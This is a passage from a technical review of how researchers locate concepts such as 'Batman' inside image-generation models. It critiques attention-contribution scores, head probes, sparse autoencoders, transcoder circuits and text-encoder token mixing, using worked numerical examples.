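The 94.7% could instead be a share of the selected locations' total score, since a few locations with very high scores can outweigh many with low ones. In that case, the locations in the first two scales would need to score at least 15 times as high on average as those in the later scales. If the researchers first averaged the scores within each scale, as they do for their heatmaps, the average for the first two scales would have to be about 70 times that for the other eight.

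Such large differences are possible but would need an explanation. Infinity uses the same text and the same blocks at every scale, so the value vector for "Batman" in a given layer should also be the same across scales. Almost all of the difference would then have to come from the attention weights. Plotting the average weight on the concept's name at each scale would show whether it falls that steeply.

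A small number of early positions could still have a large effect on the image. Yang and colleagues point out that the single position in the first scale affects the whole picture. In a final grid of 64 × 64, it covers all 4,096 cells, while each position in the 6 × 6 grid covers about 114. (They give this second number as 11, but 114 is consistent with their own statement that the first position has about 36 times as much influence.)

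### Measuring only the increase in attention

Yang and colleagues make the stronger claim that the model fixes a concept at the first scale and only refines it at later scales. They call this the Semantic Singularity Axiom. As evidence, they average the attention weights on the concept's tokens over all layers and heads to get a map for each scale. They then enlarge the previous scale's map, subtract it, and set negative values to zero. For nudity, the result is high at the first scale, close to zero at the next three, and about a ten-thousandth of its original value later on.

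They subtract the previous map because they consider raw attention cumulative. Each scale does build on the picture from the previous ones, but the model computes the attention weights anew each time, and at every position these weights sum to 1 over the text tokens. Attention to a concept can therefore stay the same from one scale to the next without any of it being carried over.

Suppose the weight on the concept is 0.045 at all 10 scales, so the model uses the word as much at the last scale as at the first. The subtraction still gives 0.045 at the first scale and zero at the other nine, which looks like strong evidence for the axiom. The method can show that attention to the concept hardly increases after the first scale, but not that the model stops using the concept at later scales.

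The first scale may still be special because the prompt also reaches it through Infinity's start token. Neither the attention weights nor LoCo's score includes this direct route, so both may underestimate how much of the concept is present at that scale.

When Yang and colleagues trained the model to remove churches by intervening only at the first scale, the share of images with a recognisable church fell from 97% to 65%. The first scale clearly matters, but because many churches remained, either it is not the only place that matters or the training was too weak. The two papers' agreement on early scales is also not fully independent, because Nanxiang Jiang is an author of both.

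### When the subject stands in the centre

LoCo averages the score at each position over many pictures, which works best if the same position has a similar role in all of them. This may not be true for a character like Batman, who can stand on the left in one picture and on the right in another. If he is in the centre of most pictures, the central positions will have the highest averages whether or not the model treats the centre differently.

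Suppose a position in a late scale scores 1 when Batman covers it and 0.1 when he does not. If he covers a central position in 70 pictures out of 100, its average is 0.73. A position near the edge, which he covers in only 10 pictures, averages 0.19. The top 5% is then likely to include the centre and leave out the edge, even though the model handles Batman the same way in both places.

A swap based on this map would give the central positions the neutral prompt in every picture. In the 10 pictures where Batman stands near the edge, the positions that draw him would still receive his name. He might disappear anyway, because the swap also changes the coarse scales, which affect the whole frame. If he remained, a researcher might mistakenly conclude that the location was wrong for the concept in general rather than only for this composition.

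By the count above, this affects at least 47% of the selected locations, which are in the third scale or later, where the grid is fine enough to distinguish the centre from the edges. These locations may account for only a small share of the total score, but the swap changes the text in all of them.

The human outlines that Jiang and colleagues saw in their heatmaps for nudity may be a sign of the same problem. If these heatmaps are averages over many prompts, as the formula for L implies, a clear outline can survive only when the figures have similar positions, sizes and poses, because scattered figures would blur into a patch. The outlines therefore partly reflect how the model composes its pictures, as well as how it processes the concept.

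The researchers varied the backgrounds, lighting and camera angles in their prompts, but this does not reliably move the subject away from the centre. A better test would compare the map from prompts such as "the Batman at the far left of a desert" with the map from prompts that put him at the far right. If the selected positions moved with him, the map would mainly show where he stands. Researchers could also find the figure in each picture first and average the scores relative to its outline. Van Gogh's style covers the whole canvas, so the subject's position should make little difference to its map.

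### What averaging over heads hides

Averaging over heads also loses information. Even at the first scale, the weight on the target word "nude" averages only 0.045 across Infinity's 1,120 heads (40 layers with 28 heads each). In an appendix, Yang and colleagues argue that the average is so low because only a few heads specialise in connecting words to visual content, with the weight reaching 0.8 in some of these. The other heads deal with grammar or visual consistency, or do very little.

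The average is compatible with this explanation. It would be 0.045 if 63 heads gave the word a weight of 0.8 and the other 1,057 gave it nothing, but also if every head gave the word a weight of 0.045. The measurement comes from one prompt and one seed, and Yang and colleagues do not show the weights of individual heads, so the figure of 0.8 remains an assertion.

They interpret the average as a sign of stable activation across all the heads, which is hard to reconcile with their own account of a few specialised heads. The average is also only about half of what the target word would receive from an even split of attention. By their count, the prompt has 12 tokens, so an even split would give each token about 0.083.

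The words for the neutral parts of the figure receive another 0.061 in total, which leaves about 0.89 for the rest of the prompt. Yang and colleagues attribute most of this to attention sinks. These are tokens with little meaning, such as the end-of-text marker, that receive attention when a head has nothing relevant to attend to, because the weights have to sum to 1. This is another reason to include the value vectors in the score, because a sink with a short value vector can receive most of the attention and still contribute very little.

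The effect of specialised heads on a layer's score depends on how the method combines the heads' vectors. Suppose all value vectors have a length of 1. In one layer, a single head gives "Batman" a weight of 0.8 and the other 27 give it nothing. In another, all 28 heads give it about 0.029, so the average weight is the same. LoCo scores the first layer 0.8 and the second only about 0.15, because it concatenates the vectors, which favours one large vector over many small ones. Zarei and colleagues' formula adds the vectors. It also gives the first layer 0.8 if the projection leaves lengths unchanged, but it could give the second anything from 0, if the vectors cancel, to 0.8, if they all point in the same direction.

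LoCo is therefore better at detecting a layer with one strongly specialised head. But it still produces one score for all the heads at each position, and the swap that follows changes the text for all 28 of them. Finding which head supplied Batman requires scoring the heads separately.

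## Reading a concept from attention heads and learned features

Jiang and colleagues give all the heads one score. Researchers can instead test the heads one at a time, or break a layer's activations into thousands of learned features and look for those that respond to Batman. Other methods map the part of the picture he occupies. With any of these methods, researchers can mistake Batman's surroundings for Batman, and few of the studies check for this directly.

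### Probing one head at a time

Image generators often leave out something the prompt asks for, such as the book in "a photo of a car and a book". Baek, Lew and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers*, examined whether an object's text token encodes the object's presence in the picture. Text tokens in FLUX can do this because they receive information from the image through joint attention.

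The researchers trained a linear probe on each of the 1,368 attention heads in FLUX.1-dev. Each probe used the key vector for an object's name to predict whether the finished picture would contain that object. Two vision models labelled the pictures, and the researchers kept only the cases where both agreed, which left 822 examples covering 71 objects. Each object had equal numbers of present and absent cases, so a probe could not score well just by learning that some objects, such as toasters, are often missing.

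Probes on the early layers did little better than guessing, probably because the text tokens still contained little information from the image. In the middle layers, the best head reached 91.0% accuracy, and 300 heads exceeded 80%. Luck cannot explain this, because even with only 168 validation examples, the best of 1,368 useless probes would probably score only a little over 60%.

Early in generation, the probes predicted that almost every object was absent, including those that appeared later. For the prompt "a photo of a car and a book", the predicted probability began to rise at the fourth step for the book and at the fifth for the car, just as each became visible. A head that predicts the car correctly may therefore only reflect image content that other parts of the model have already produced.

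To test whether the signal also affects the picture, the researchers changed the key vector k of the object's name:

k ← k + α · σ · θ

Here θ is a vector of length 1 that points from the average key vector for present objects to the average for absent ones, σ is the spread of the key vectors along that direction, and α sets the strength of the change. The change applies to the 300 most accurate heads during the first 15 of 30 steps. Pushing the key towards "absent" made the model draw the object more often. The table shows accuracy on prompts that name two or six objects.

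| Change to the key vectors | Two objects | Six objects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 18% |
| Learned direction, 300 most accurate heads | 92% | 40% |
| Opposite direction, same heads | 72% | 2% |
| Random direction, same heads | 84% | 30% |
| Learned direction, 300 random heads | 82% | 17% |

Making the same change in random heads had almost no effect, so the choice of heads clearly matters. The direction matters less than the researchers suggest, because with six objects a random direction produced more than half of the gain. Much of the effect may come from disturbing these heads in any way.

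A second test gives better evidence that the signal is specific to one object. In 100 pictures with a missing object, changing the key of that object's name made the object appear in 70% of cases. Changing the keys of objects already present made it appear in only 14%.

The results were weaker in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, where the 100 best heads exceeded 77% and accuracy on two objects rose from 82% to 89%. This model receives text tokens from CLIP and T5, but only the T5 tokens were informative.

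Baek and colleagues report no control for the other object in the prompt or for the scene. The poor results in the early layers are some evidence that the other object's name is not enough to predict whether the car will appear, because T5 mixes information between words and the early probes could have used that name. The scene is harder to rule out, because the middle layers get information about it from the picture. For example, a probe might learn that when one object fills the frame, the other is probably missing.

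These probes detect whether a named object is present, regardless of which object it is. A probe for Batman alone would more easily learn the wrong feature. If the training pictures show Batman above dark cities and other characters in daylight, the probe can reach high accuracy by detecting darkness. Showing Batman and the other characters in the same settings would remove this shortcut, and testing the probe on settings absent from the training pictures would show whether it had learned a different shortcut.

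### What a sparse autoencoder learns

One head can respond to several things at once. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them by rebuilding each activation vector from a small number of learned features:

z = ReLU(W_enc · x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec · z + b_dec

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σᵢ |zᵢ|

The vector x is the original activation and x̂ is its reconstruction. Each entry of z is the activity of one feature, and each column of W_dec is the vector that one feature adds to the reconstruction. ReLU sets negative values to zero. The first part of the loss penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises feature activity, and λ sets the balance between them. Some versions limit activity differently; *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (2026), for example, keeps only the largest feature activations in each batch.

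This loss does not require separate features for Batman and the dark city. Suppose that Batman adds the vector (3, 0) to an activation, the city adds (0, 4), and the two always occur together. Two separate features of length 1 would have activations of 3 and 4, for a penalty of 7λ. A single feature of length 1 in the direction (3, 4) would reconstruct the vector equally well with an activation of 5, for a penalty of 5λ. A combined "Batman in a dark city" feature therefore gives a lower loss unless the two appear apart often enough in the training data.

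*Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations* (2026) addresses this by choosing the features in advance. It reserves a block of features for each concept and trains that block only on prompts that contain the concept. Objects such as a coffee cup and environments such as a bar have separate blocks, and the 1,500 training prompts combine them in different ways. This should help, but anything without its own block can still end up in another concept's block. For example, if every prompt with a coffee cup also implied morning light, the cup's block could learn the light too.

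The method also works on Stable Diffusion 3.5's prompt embeddings, before image generation starts. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) trains sparse autoencoders on the output of a late layer in Stable Diffusion's text encoder, treating each token as a separate example. The features in both studies can be used to change what the generator receives, but they do not show where concepts are represented inside it.

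### Tracing a circuit through FLUX

*DifFRACT* analyzes the generator with transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but learn to predict a feed-forward network's output from its input. Their features therefore describe what the network computes, so researchers can trace how one feature affects later ones.

The researchers trained 32 transcoders on FLUX.1-schnell, a version that needs only four denoising steps. These cover the text and image streams in the first 16 of its 19 double-stream blocks. Each transcoder expands 3,072 numbers into 49,152 features, of which between 23 and 605 are active on average. To find out what activates a feature, such as one for cats, the method works backwards:

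1. Run the model on a prompt and record its internal values at one denoising step.
2. Fix the attention weights and the normalisation factors at their recorded values. Replace each feed-forward network with its transcoder, plus a correction for the transcoder's error.
3. Calculate how much each earlier feature contributes to the target. This is the feature's activation multiplied by the effect that one unit of it has on the target.
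4. Repeat the calculation for the most influential of those features, up to 1,000 times, and remove the weak connections.

With these values fixed, the remaining calculation is linear, so the contributions add up exactly to the target's input, apart from a constant. The result is a graph of how features feed into one another. It shows what passes through attention but not why the model attends where it does.

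The graphs are incomplete, especially for images. In the pruned graphs, features account for 84% of the input to targets in the text stream but only 46% in the image stream, where error terms account for another 30%. The graphs also omit the 38 single-stream blocks. When the researchers replaced all 32 networks with transcoders and left out the corrections, the pictures kept their composition but lost fine detail. The average cosine similarity between the new and original latents was 0.78, where 1 would mean they point in the same direction.

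Interventions support some of the graphs' predictions. Across 20 targets, the text stream's share of the contributions fell from 89.9% at the first step to 5.4% at the fourth. Reversing the text features for "cat" in the first two steps removed the cat from 72.2% of pictures, while reversing them in the last two steps removed it from none. Baek and colleagues similarly found no further gain from continuing their intervention beyond the first half of generation.

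Contributions in these graphs can be positive or negative, unlike the length of a vector. For example, one text feature that fires on "dog" suppresses cat features. Reversing the dog features alone produced a cat in one of 36 pictures. Reversing this text feature as well produced a cat in 13 of 36, even though the researchers reversed the dog features less strongly.

### A baseball bat without baseball

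*DifFRACT* also separates a concept from things associated with it. For "a baseball bat on a table", the researchers chose five features that fire on the words "baseball bat" and five influential features that do not. The second group responds to things like batters, hands and gloves. The graph includes only active features, so the features in this group must have been active somewhere in the prompt, even though the prompt mentions no batter or glove.

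The researchers multiplied the activations in each group by −15 and applied the same features to 16 prompts with three seeds each. Annotators compared the pictures with the originals without knowing which features had changed. Reversing the associated features left a bat-shaped object that was no longer recognisable as a baseball bat, usually a plain stick, in 87.5% of pictures. Reversing the features on the words themselves did this in 27.1% of pictures and more often removed the bat or replaced it with something else, such as a ball.

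This is a problem for methods that score only the concept's own tokens, because they would miss the features that made the stick a baseball bat. It also makes the concept harder to separate from its context, since a glove beside the bat is context but baseball is arguably part of what a baseball bat is.

The size of the effect is uncertain. A vision-language model judging the same pictures gave a figure of 37.5%, compared with the annotators' 87.5%, because it classified many objects as clear bats that the annotators considered plain sticks. Multiplying by −15 is also much stronger than switching a feature off (multiplying by zero), so some of the damage may come from pushing the model into an unusual state.

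Another experiment shows a feature affecting the scene as well as its apparent concept. Two image features, one in layer 11 and one in layer 12, respond to reflections. In pictures where reversing the feature removed or weakened the reflection, the water or mirror remained intact in 86.4% of cases for layer 11 but only 37.5% for layer 12. Looking at where the features fired would not have revealed this difference. As a control, the researchers reversed two features that the graph ranked as unimportant, and all 85 pictures stayed unchanged.

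Sometimes the association cannot be removed without losing the object. When asked for a white stop sign, FLUX tends to draw a red one, and reversing one red feature together with three associated features from its graph usually corrected the colour. Across eight prompts of this kind, features chosen from the graph produced the requested colour in 82.1% of pictures. Features chosen because they tend to fire together with the red one produced it in 76.7%, which was not significantly different, but they destroyed the object more often (21.7% versus 13.8%). For a blue strawberry, the graph's features destroyed the fruit with all 30 random seeds, perhaps because red is too much a part of how the model draws a strawberry.

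All these examples came from an exploratory search through roughly 2,000 features and 150 graphs, so they show what the method can find but don't measure how often it works. The transcoders were also trained on prompts by Midjourney users, who presumably ask for Batman at night more often than in a desert, so a feature that appears to represent Batman could also partly represent night.

### Mapping a concept in the picture

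A map of where Batman appears could help check whether a head or feature responds to him or to the city. The simplest map uses raw attention weights, but these can be high for reasons unrelated to the prompt. *Exploring Attention Sinks in Text-to-Image Transformers from Diffusion and Autoregressive Models* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that attention in diffusion models such as FLUX.1 gathers at the corners of the image and near the boundary between text and image tokens. A bright corner in a map may therefore be unrelated to the sky behind Batman.

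*ConceptAttention* adds extra tokens for words such as "cat" and "sky". These tokens attend to the image and to each other, but the image and prompt tokens don't attend to them, so the picture stays the same. For each image patch, the method compares the patch's attention output, rather than its raw attention weights, with the output of every extra token. A softmax then turns the similarities into a share for each concept. On a standard set of 4,276 photographs, the resulting maps overlapped the labelled outlines by an average of 71.0%, compared with 59.9% for FLUX's raw attention.

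The other words in the list control for context by competing for each patch. The researchers used a fixed list of background words, including "background", "grass" and "sky". In an invented example, a patch of skyline has a similarity of 2 to "Batman" and 1 each to "grass" and "sky", so "Batman" receives 58% of the patch. Adding "city" with a similarity of 4 reduces that share to 11%, so the map depends on whether the researcher included "city" in the list.

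Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *AnchorDiff*, found that running *ConceptAttention* on Stable Diffusion 3.5 without background words lowered its average overlap from 72.0% to 55.2%. They also found that maps for one object often spill onto similar objects nearby, which they call concept leakage. To measure it, they collected 1,272 images containing two or three easily confused objects, such as a lion, a tiger and a leopard, with a separate outline for each object.

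*AnchorDiff* starts from the single patch that responds most strongly to the word. It then spreads outwards, but only between patches that attend to the rest of the image in similar ways, which usually keeps it inside one object. The starting patch was on the right object in about 90% of cases. With *AnchorDiff* in Stable Diffusion 3.5, 12.2% of the response that fell on outlined objects was on the wrong one, compared with 19.1% for *Seg4Diff*, 26.4% for *ConceptAttention* and 28.5% for raw attention. A map that covered all the objects evenly would score about 55%.

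This measure ignores the background, so a lion's map could cover the whole savannah without worsening the score. The dataset also tests objects that look alike rather than objects that belong together, so it might reveal confusion between Batman and another caped figure but not between Batman and his car. In *AnchorDiff*, a wrong starting patch spoils the whole map, and if two lions stand far apart, the method may find only one.

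Choosing particular heads might also make maps more precise. *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation* (2026) builds maps from the heads most relevant to a concept instead of averaging over all heads. When an ambiguous word leads the model to draw two different things, the heads associated with each meaning often focus on different parts of the picture. But one head may not be enough, because *Seg4Diff* found that in a layer where text and image align well, individual heads attend to different parts of the same object. A map from one head might show Batman's cape and miss his cowl.

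## How the rest of the prompt gets into the concept's words

Attention contribution measures what the image receives from the word "Batman", but this doesn't generally isolate the concept of Batman. The text encoder mixes information between tokens before the image network receives them, so the vector for "Batman" can contain information from the rest of the prompt, and the vectors for other words can contain information about Batman.

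### Which tokens can read which

In CLIP's text encoder, each token attends only to itself and the tokens before it. Chen, Tseng and colleagues (2024), in *A Cat Is A Cat (Not A Dog!)*, write this rule as a mask M, which the encoder adds to the match scores QKᵀ before the softmax. The entry Mᵢⱼ is 0 if token j is at or before token i, and −∞ if it comes later, which the softmax turns into a weight of zero. In "the Batman walking through a desert", the vector for "Batman" therefore contains nothing from "desert", but the vector for "desert" can contain a good deal from "Batman". In "a desert crossed by the Batman", the reverse is true.

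PixArt-α, FLUX and Infinity use versions of T5, which has no such mask, so information can pass between "Batman" and "desert" in both directions. SANA's language model, Gemma, has one, like CLIP, so information passes only from earlier words to later ones.

CLIP also adds an end-of-text marker after the last word and fills the remaining positions with padding. These tokens come after the whole prompt, so their vectors can contain information from all of it. The image network receives these vectors along with the others.

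### The first animal in the prompt

Chen and colleagues studied how this mixing affects Stable Diffusion 1.4. They wrote 400 prompts of the form "a cat and a dog", using 17 animals, and checked the pictures with an object detector that matched human labels 81% of the time. The model drew only the first animal in 46% of pictures and only the second in 20%. Reversing the order of the names reversed the bias.

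They then masked the vectors of some words after the encoder had run, so the remaining vectors still contained any information the encoder had added from the masked words. The masks for a single animal also covered the word "and". A blend is a creature with features of both animals, and the blend column includes pictures that also show a separate animal.

| Masked words | Only first animal | Only second animal | Both | Blend | Neither |
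|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 20% | 12.25% | 20.25% | 1.5% |
| All | 33.25% | 42% | 3% | 17.75% | 4% |
| First animal | 3% | 82% | 2.75% | 9% | 3.25% |
| Second animal | 89% | 1.75% | 0.5% | 4.25% | 4.5% |

With every word masked, 96% of pictures still showed at least one of the animals or a blend of them. The markers and padding evidently contained information from the animals' names.

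The last two rows are also consistent with the mask. After masking, the first animal still appeared in some form in 14.75% of pictures, and the second in 6.5%. Information about either animal can survive in the end-of-text tokens, but only information about the first can also survive in the second animal's vector. The model's general preference for the first animal may also contribute.

In *Token Merging for Training-Free Semantic Binding in Text-to-Image Synthesis*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2024) found both kinds of mixing in SD-XL with the prompt "a cat wearing sunglasses and a dog wearing a hat". When they gave the image network only the vector for "dog", the dog often wore the cat's sunglasses. When they gave it only the end-of-text vectors, the pictures closely resembled those from the full prompt.

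### Drawing a picture from one token

The most detailed study of this mixing is by Kaplan, Toker and colleagues (2025), in *Follow the Flow*. Their main experiments use FLUX.1-schnell, with T5 as the main encoder. To find out what a token's vector contains, they isolate it:

1. Encode the full prompt.
2. Separately encode a sequence that consists only of padding.
3. Keep the vector under study from the first step, and replace all the others with padding vectors from the second.
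4. Generate an image, and ask a vision-language model what it shows.

Unlike a linear probe, this method finds only what the image network can turn into a picture.

The researchers took 1,053 prompts from two standard collections and divided them into items, which are words or fixed expressions with a single meaning, such as "teddy bear". For 89% of items, at least one token could produce the whole item by itself, and usually only one or two could. T5 splits "pelican" into "pe", "lic" and "an", and only "lic" produces the bird. For "San Francisco's Golden Gate Bridge", the vector for "Gate" was enough to produce the bridge.

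In items of two or more tokens, 52% of the tokens were not enough on their own to generate the item. Removing these tokens rarely spoiled a picture that had matched its prompt, and the overall failure rate fell from 16.5% to 13%. That is a difference of 12 prompts out of 339, so it is safer to conclude that the tokens were mostly unnecessary than that removing them improves the pictures. A score summed over every token in a long name may therefore include tokens that contribute little to the concept.

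In encoders where each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, an item's last token usually carries it, which matches the causal location that Basu and colleagues found in Stable Diffusion's text encoder. But in SDXL-Turbo, a fast version of SD-XL, no single token was enough to generate the item for 55% of items. The end-of-text vector alone produced a picture that matched the prompt in 62% of cases, compared with 73% for the full prompt. The isolation method replaces this vector with one from an empty prompt, so it may work less well with CLIP.

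### When one item changes another

To test for mixing between items, Kaplan and colleagues generated two pictures of each item, one from the item's vectors as encoded within the full prompt and one with the item's text alone as the prompt. If another item from the full prompt appeared in the first picture but not in the second, they counted this as information flowing between the two items.

They found such a flow in 1,699 of 15,950 pairs, or 10.65%. It went forwards and backwards about equally often, as expected from T5. In SANA the rate was 17.45%. Some of this mixing is useful, since "old" should affect "man" in "an old man". After they excluded pairs that belong together in this way, 6.5% remained in FLUX.1-schnell.

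Each prompt contains many pairs, so even a figure as low as 10.65% means about 1.6 flows per prompt, if the pairs come from all 1,053 prompts. The test also misses influences that don't add a recognisable item, such as a change in Batman's posture or in the light on his cape.

However, the estimate is rough. In a sample of these cases, the vision-language model's answers differed from those of human annotators 19% of the time, which is more than the rate it was used to measure. The description of the method also omits FLUX's pooled text embedding. If that vector still came from the full prompt, some of the apparent mixing could have reached the image through it. The pooled embedding can't explain much, though, because almost 90% of pairs showed no flow.

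The rest of a prompt can change what a word means without adding a second object to it. In the researchers' example, FLUX draws "a businesswoman on a runway" on a fashion runway and "a businessman on a runway" on an airport runway. When the researchers isolated the vector for "runway" from each prompt, each vector produced the same kind of runway as its full prompt. The person's gender had changed the meaning of "runway" before image generation began, so a score computed on that word would measure a different concept in each prompt.

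Kaplan and colleagues then replaced this vector with one from "runway" encoded alone, and the businesswoman appeared at an airport. They describe this as the intended, unbiased result, but the prompt doesn't specify which kind of runway. Encoding a word alone gives the model's default meaning, which is not necessarily neutral. For example, "Batman" encoded alone might still suggest a dark city.

To test this beyond one example, the researchers collected 110 prompts in which FLUX misread an ambiguous word despite clear context, such as a "standing zebra" near a bus station that became a zebra crossing. In 93% of these cases, the isolated item already had the wrong meaning, so the error arose in the text encoder. Because the researchers chose prompts that had failed, the test doesn't measure how common such errors are. With the same prompts, Google's closed model Nano Banana made the error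 in 26% of cases, rising to 42% when the ambiguous word came after the misleading one.

### Why averaging the prompt hides the concept

If one or two tokens carry most of a concept, averaging over the whole prompt should hide it. Li, Deng and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *FADE* while removing concepts from text-to-video models. Their system adds a separate module for each concept, with a gate between 0 and 1 that sets how strongly the module acts. The gate has to open for prompts that name the concept and stay closed for others, even if both describe similar scenes.

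They first compared a single vector for the prompt with a single vector for the concept. They tried averaging all the tokens and using only the last word, in two vector spaces. For five test concepts, including parachutes, churches and Van Gogh, prompts with and without the concept differed by less than 0.025 in their typical similarity to it. With their standard setting and a threshold halfway between the two typical similarities, the gate would barely separate the groups, at about 0.56 for one and 0.44 for the other.

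Averaging explains much of this. If only one token in 20 differs between two prompts, the averages differ by only a twentieth of that token's difference. Using the last word instead does not help when the prompt is about a spaniel running through a field and the last word is "field".

Li and colleagues also tried subtracting the average vector of many neutral prompts. This helped with concepts that are not objects but worsened results for spaniels and churches. The spaniel and church prompts share outdoor settings and movement with the neutral prompts, and the subtraction removed part of the useful signal along with these shared features.

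Their solution was to compare every token of the prompt p with every token of the concept c and keep only the best match:

sim(p, c) = maxᵢ,ⱼ ⟨hₚ[i], h_c[j]⟩

The vectors hₚ[i] and h_c[j] have length 1, so each product is a cosine similarity. The difference now exceeded 0.04 for all five concepts. This is still small, since the same calculation would give gates of about 0.60 and 0.40. Li and colleagues therefore set the threshold and steepness separately for each concept. They do not report how the two matching rules compare on finished videos.

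Looking at single tokens recovers a concept that averaging hides, but the best match can be a word that doesn't refer to the concept. "An English garden" can trigger the module for English springer spaniels, and an ordinary van can trigger the one for Van Gogh. Li and colleagues accepted some false alarms because matching only the word "spaniel" would make the module act on other spaniel breeds too.

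### Two errors in one score

This mixing causes two errors in methods that locate concepts inside the image network. Information about the context leaks into the concept's own tokens, so the score counts it as part of the concept. The score also misses information about the concept that leaks into other tokens.

Both can occur in "the Batman walking through a desert". The table uses invented numbers to show what one image position might receive in one block of a model that uses T5. Batman and the desert correspond to two perpendicular directions.

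| Token | Batman | Desert | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Batman" | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| "walking" | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| "desert" | 1 | 6 | 6.1 |
| End-of-text marker | 3 | 2 | 3.6 |

The block's score for Batman is 5, the length of the vector from his name. Only 4 units of that vector are Batman, and the desert accounts for the rest of the length. The other tokens supply another 5 units of Batman, so the block receives 9 in total, and the score leaves out more than half of them.

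These errors can change the ranking. A second block might receive 4 units of Batman from his name and nothing from the desert. It would score 4 and rank below the first, although both receive the same amount of Batman from his name. A third block might receive Batman only through the end-of-text marker and score zero.

The prompt swap avoids the second error, because encoding "a character walking through a desert" removes Batman from every token. But researchers usually swap the prompt only in the blocks with the highest scores. The third block would never be among them, so it would keep receiving the concept prompt and could still draw the cape. This might be one reason some concepts seem to need so many blocks.

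With CLIP, the errors also depend on word order. If the name comes first, only the second error can occur. If it comes last, his vector can contain information about the whole setting, and only the end-of-text tokens can pick up information about him.

### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is to vary the context, as Zarei and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues do. This requires generating more images, and it removes less of the leaked context than one might expect, because both teams average the lengths of vectors. Suppose every setting adds 3 units to the 4 units of Batman, each in a different direction perpendicular to Batman's. Every prompt's vector then has length 5, so the average length is also 5.

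Averaging the vectors before taking the length would work better. If the settings' directions are at right angles to one another, the leaked part shrinks to about 0.3 over 100 prompts, and the length falls to almost exactly 4. But Batman's own contributions can also cancel if they point in different directions in different pictures. Neither kind of average recovers the information that leaked out of his name.

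A second remedy is to encode the concept alone and insert its vector into the full prompt. When Kaplan and colleagues did this for the 110 misread prompts, the error rate fell from 94% to 14% in FLUX.1-schnell and from 79% to 20% in FLUX.1-dev. They encoded each item with its own modifiers, such as "standing zebra" instead of "zebra", because encoding the noun alone would also lose wanted information.

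When Chen and colleagues replaced the second animal's vector with one from "a photo of a dog", the share of pictures with only that animal rose from 20% to 30.25%, but the share with both animals fell from 12.25% to 7%. The word's original vector apparently helped the model combine the two. Blends fell only from 20.25% to 17.25%, so leakage into that one word does not explain most of them. A researcher who measures contributions after such a replacement is also studying a slightly different input from the one people normally use.

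In *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) designed an edit to Stable Diffusion's attention weights to leave a chosen list of other concepts unchanged. Recognition of other objects still fell by an average of 2.4 percentage points. The researchers attribute this partly to attention in the text encoder and partly to the information about word position in each vector, both of which make the vector for "church" in a sentence differ from the one they had protected. In FLUX, they instead edited the encoders' embedding layers, before the tokens mix, and the loss was 0.6 points, though the change of model may account for some of the difference. For localisation, the vector for "Batman" at this earlier stage contains nothing from the rest of the prompt, but it does not show which image blocks will use the concept.

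The third remedy is to find leaked information by swapping or isolating tokens one at a time. A researcher could keep the "desert" vector from the Batman prompt, take every other vector from the neutral prompt, and see whether a cape appears. If none does, the token could count towards the score. This requires at least one picture per token and seed, and Kaplan and colleagues estimate that their experiments took about 480 GPU hours. They also trained a small classifier to predict from the vectors alone which tokens are redundant. It was 83% accurate and needed no images, but it learned to identify tokens that represent their own item, so it does not show which ones contain information about Batman.

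Hu and colleagues use a related swap for CLIP's end-of-text tokens, taking them from the shorter prompt "a cat and a dog" so that the hat and sunglasses can't affect the picture through them. Swapping in the end-of-text tokens from "a character walking through a desert" would similarly stop Batman from affecting the picture through those tokens. If he disappeared, this would show that the end-of-text tokens mattered, but the word "Batman" could easily still produce him.

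In models with cross-attention, a score could also compare the two whole prompts directly. At each block, the researcher would compute what the image receives from all the tokens of the Batman prompt and, with the image held fixed, from all the tokens of the neutral prompt, then take the length of the difference. This score would include information about Batman that had leaked into other tokens, and most of the desert's contribution would cancel. It would roughly double the cross-attention computation. Like the prompt swap, it would measure only what distinguishes Batman from "a character", and some of the desert's contribution would remain if Batman's name had changed how the encoder represented the desert.

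## How a scene produces concepts that the prompt does not name

A prompt can suggest Batman without naming him, because models learn a concept together with its usual surroundings. Photographs of ducks, for example, usually show them on or near water, so a model learns to draw both unless enough photographs show ducks elsewhere. *Image Generation from Contextually Contradictory Prompts* (Huberman, Patashnik and colleagues, 2025) reports that the prompt "a duck" almost always produces a water background, and "a polar bear" produces snow.

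*DOS* (2025) looks for the source of such associations in training captions. It measures how often two objects share a caption by dividing the number of captions that contain both by the number that contain at least one. Objects that tend to have different backgrounds shared captions significantly less often than objects with similar backgrounds. More than 63% of the captions also had fewer than three noun phrases, so many were too short to name a subject, its surroundings and whatever else was in view. A model trained on such short captions has to associate the unnamed parts of the picture with the word for the subject.

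These associations can override the prompt. *Training Priors Predict Text-To-Image Model Performance* (2023) found that the more often a combination such as "astronaut riding horse" appeared in the training data, the better Stable Diffusion 2.1 drew it and the worse it drew the reverse, "horse riding astronaut".

The association between a person's gender and the rest of the scene can work in both directions. *Stable Diffusion Exposed* (2023) suggests that Stable Diffusion draws the objects named in a prompt fairly consistently, but that the unnamed surroundings may depend on the person's gender. *How Bias Binds* (Li, Chang and Chen, 2025) gives the reverse example of "an assistant wearing a pink hat", where the hat can make the assistant more likely to be a woman.

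### Words that attend to things they do not name

Huberman and colleagues examined attention maps to see which parts of a picture each word affects. In "a howling wolf", the word "howling" had strong attention links to the wolf's mouth and also to the moon, which the prompt doesn't mention. Likewise, "dragon" had links to flames in a prompt that didn't mention fire. They conclude that a word's vector contains information about things that usually accompany what the word names.

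The maps are consistent with this, but they don't prove that "howling" produced the moon. Once a moon is in the picture for some other reason, its patches may attend to "howling" because the model associates the two. A stronger test would be to keep the seed, replace "howling" with "sleeping", and count how often the moon disappears.

Associations can also make two words compete for the same part of the picture. For "a woman writing with a dart", both "writing" and "dart" attended to the area around her hand, but "writing" was stronger there, and the model drew a pen. Huberman and colleagues call this a contextual contradiction. Concept A contradicts concept B if the model associates A with a third concept, C, that conflicts with B. Here, the model associates writing (A) with a pen (C), which takes the place of the dart (B) in her hand.

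### Removed concepts that return

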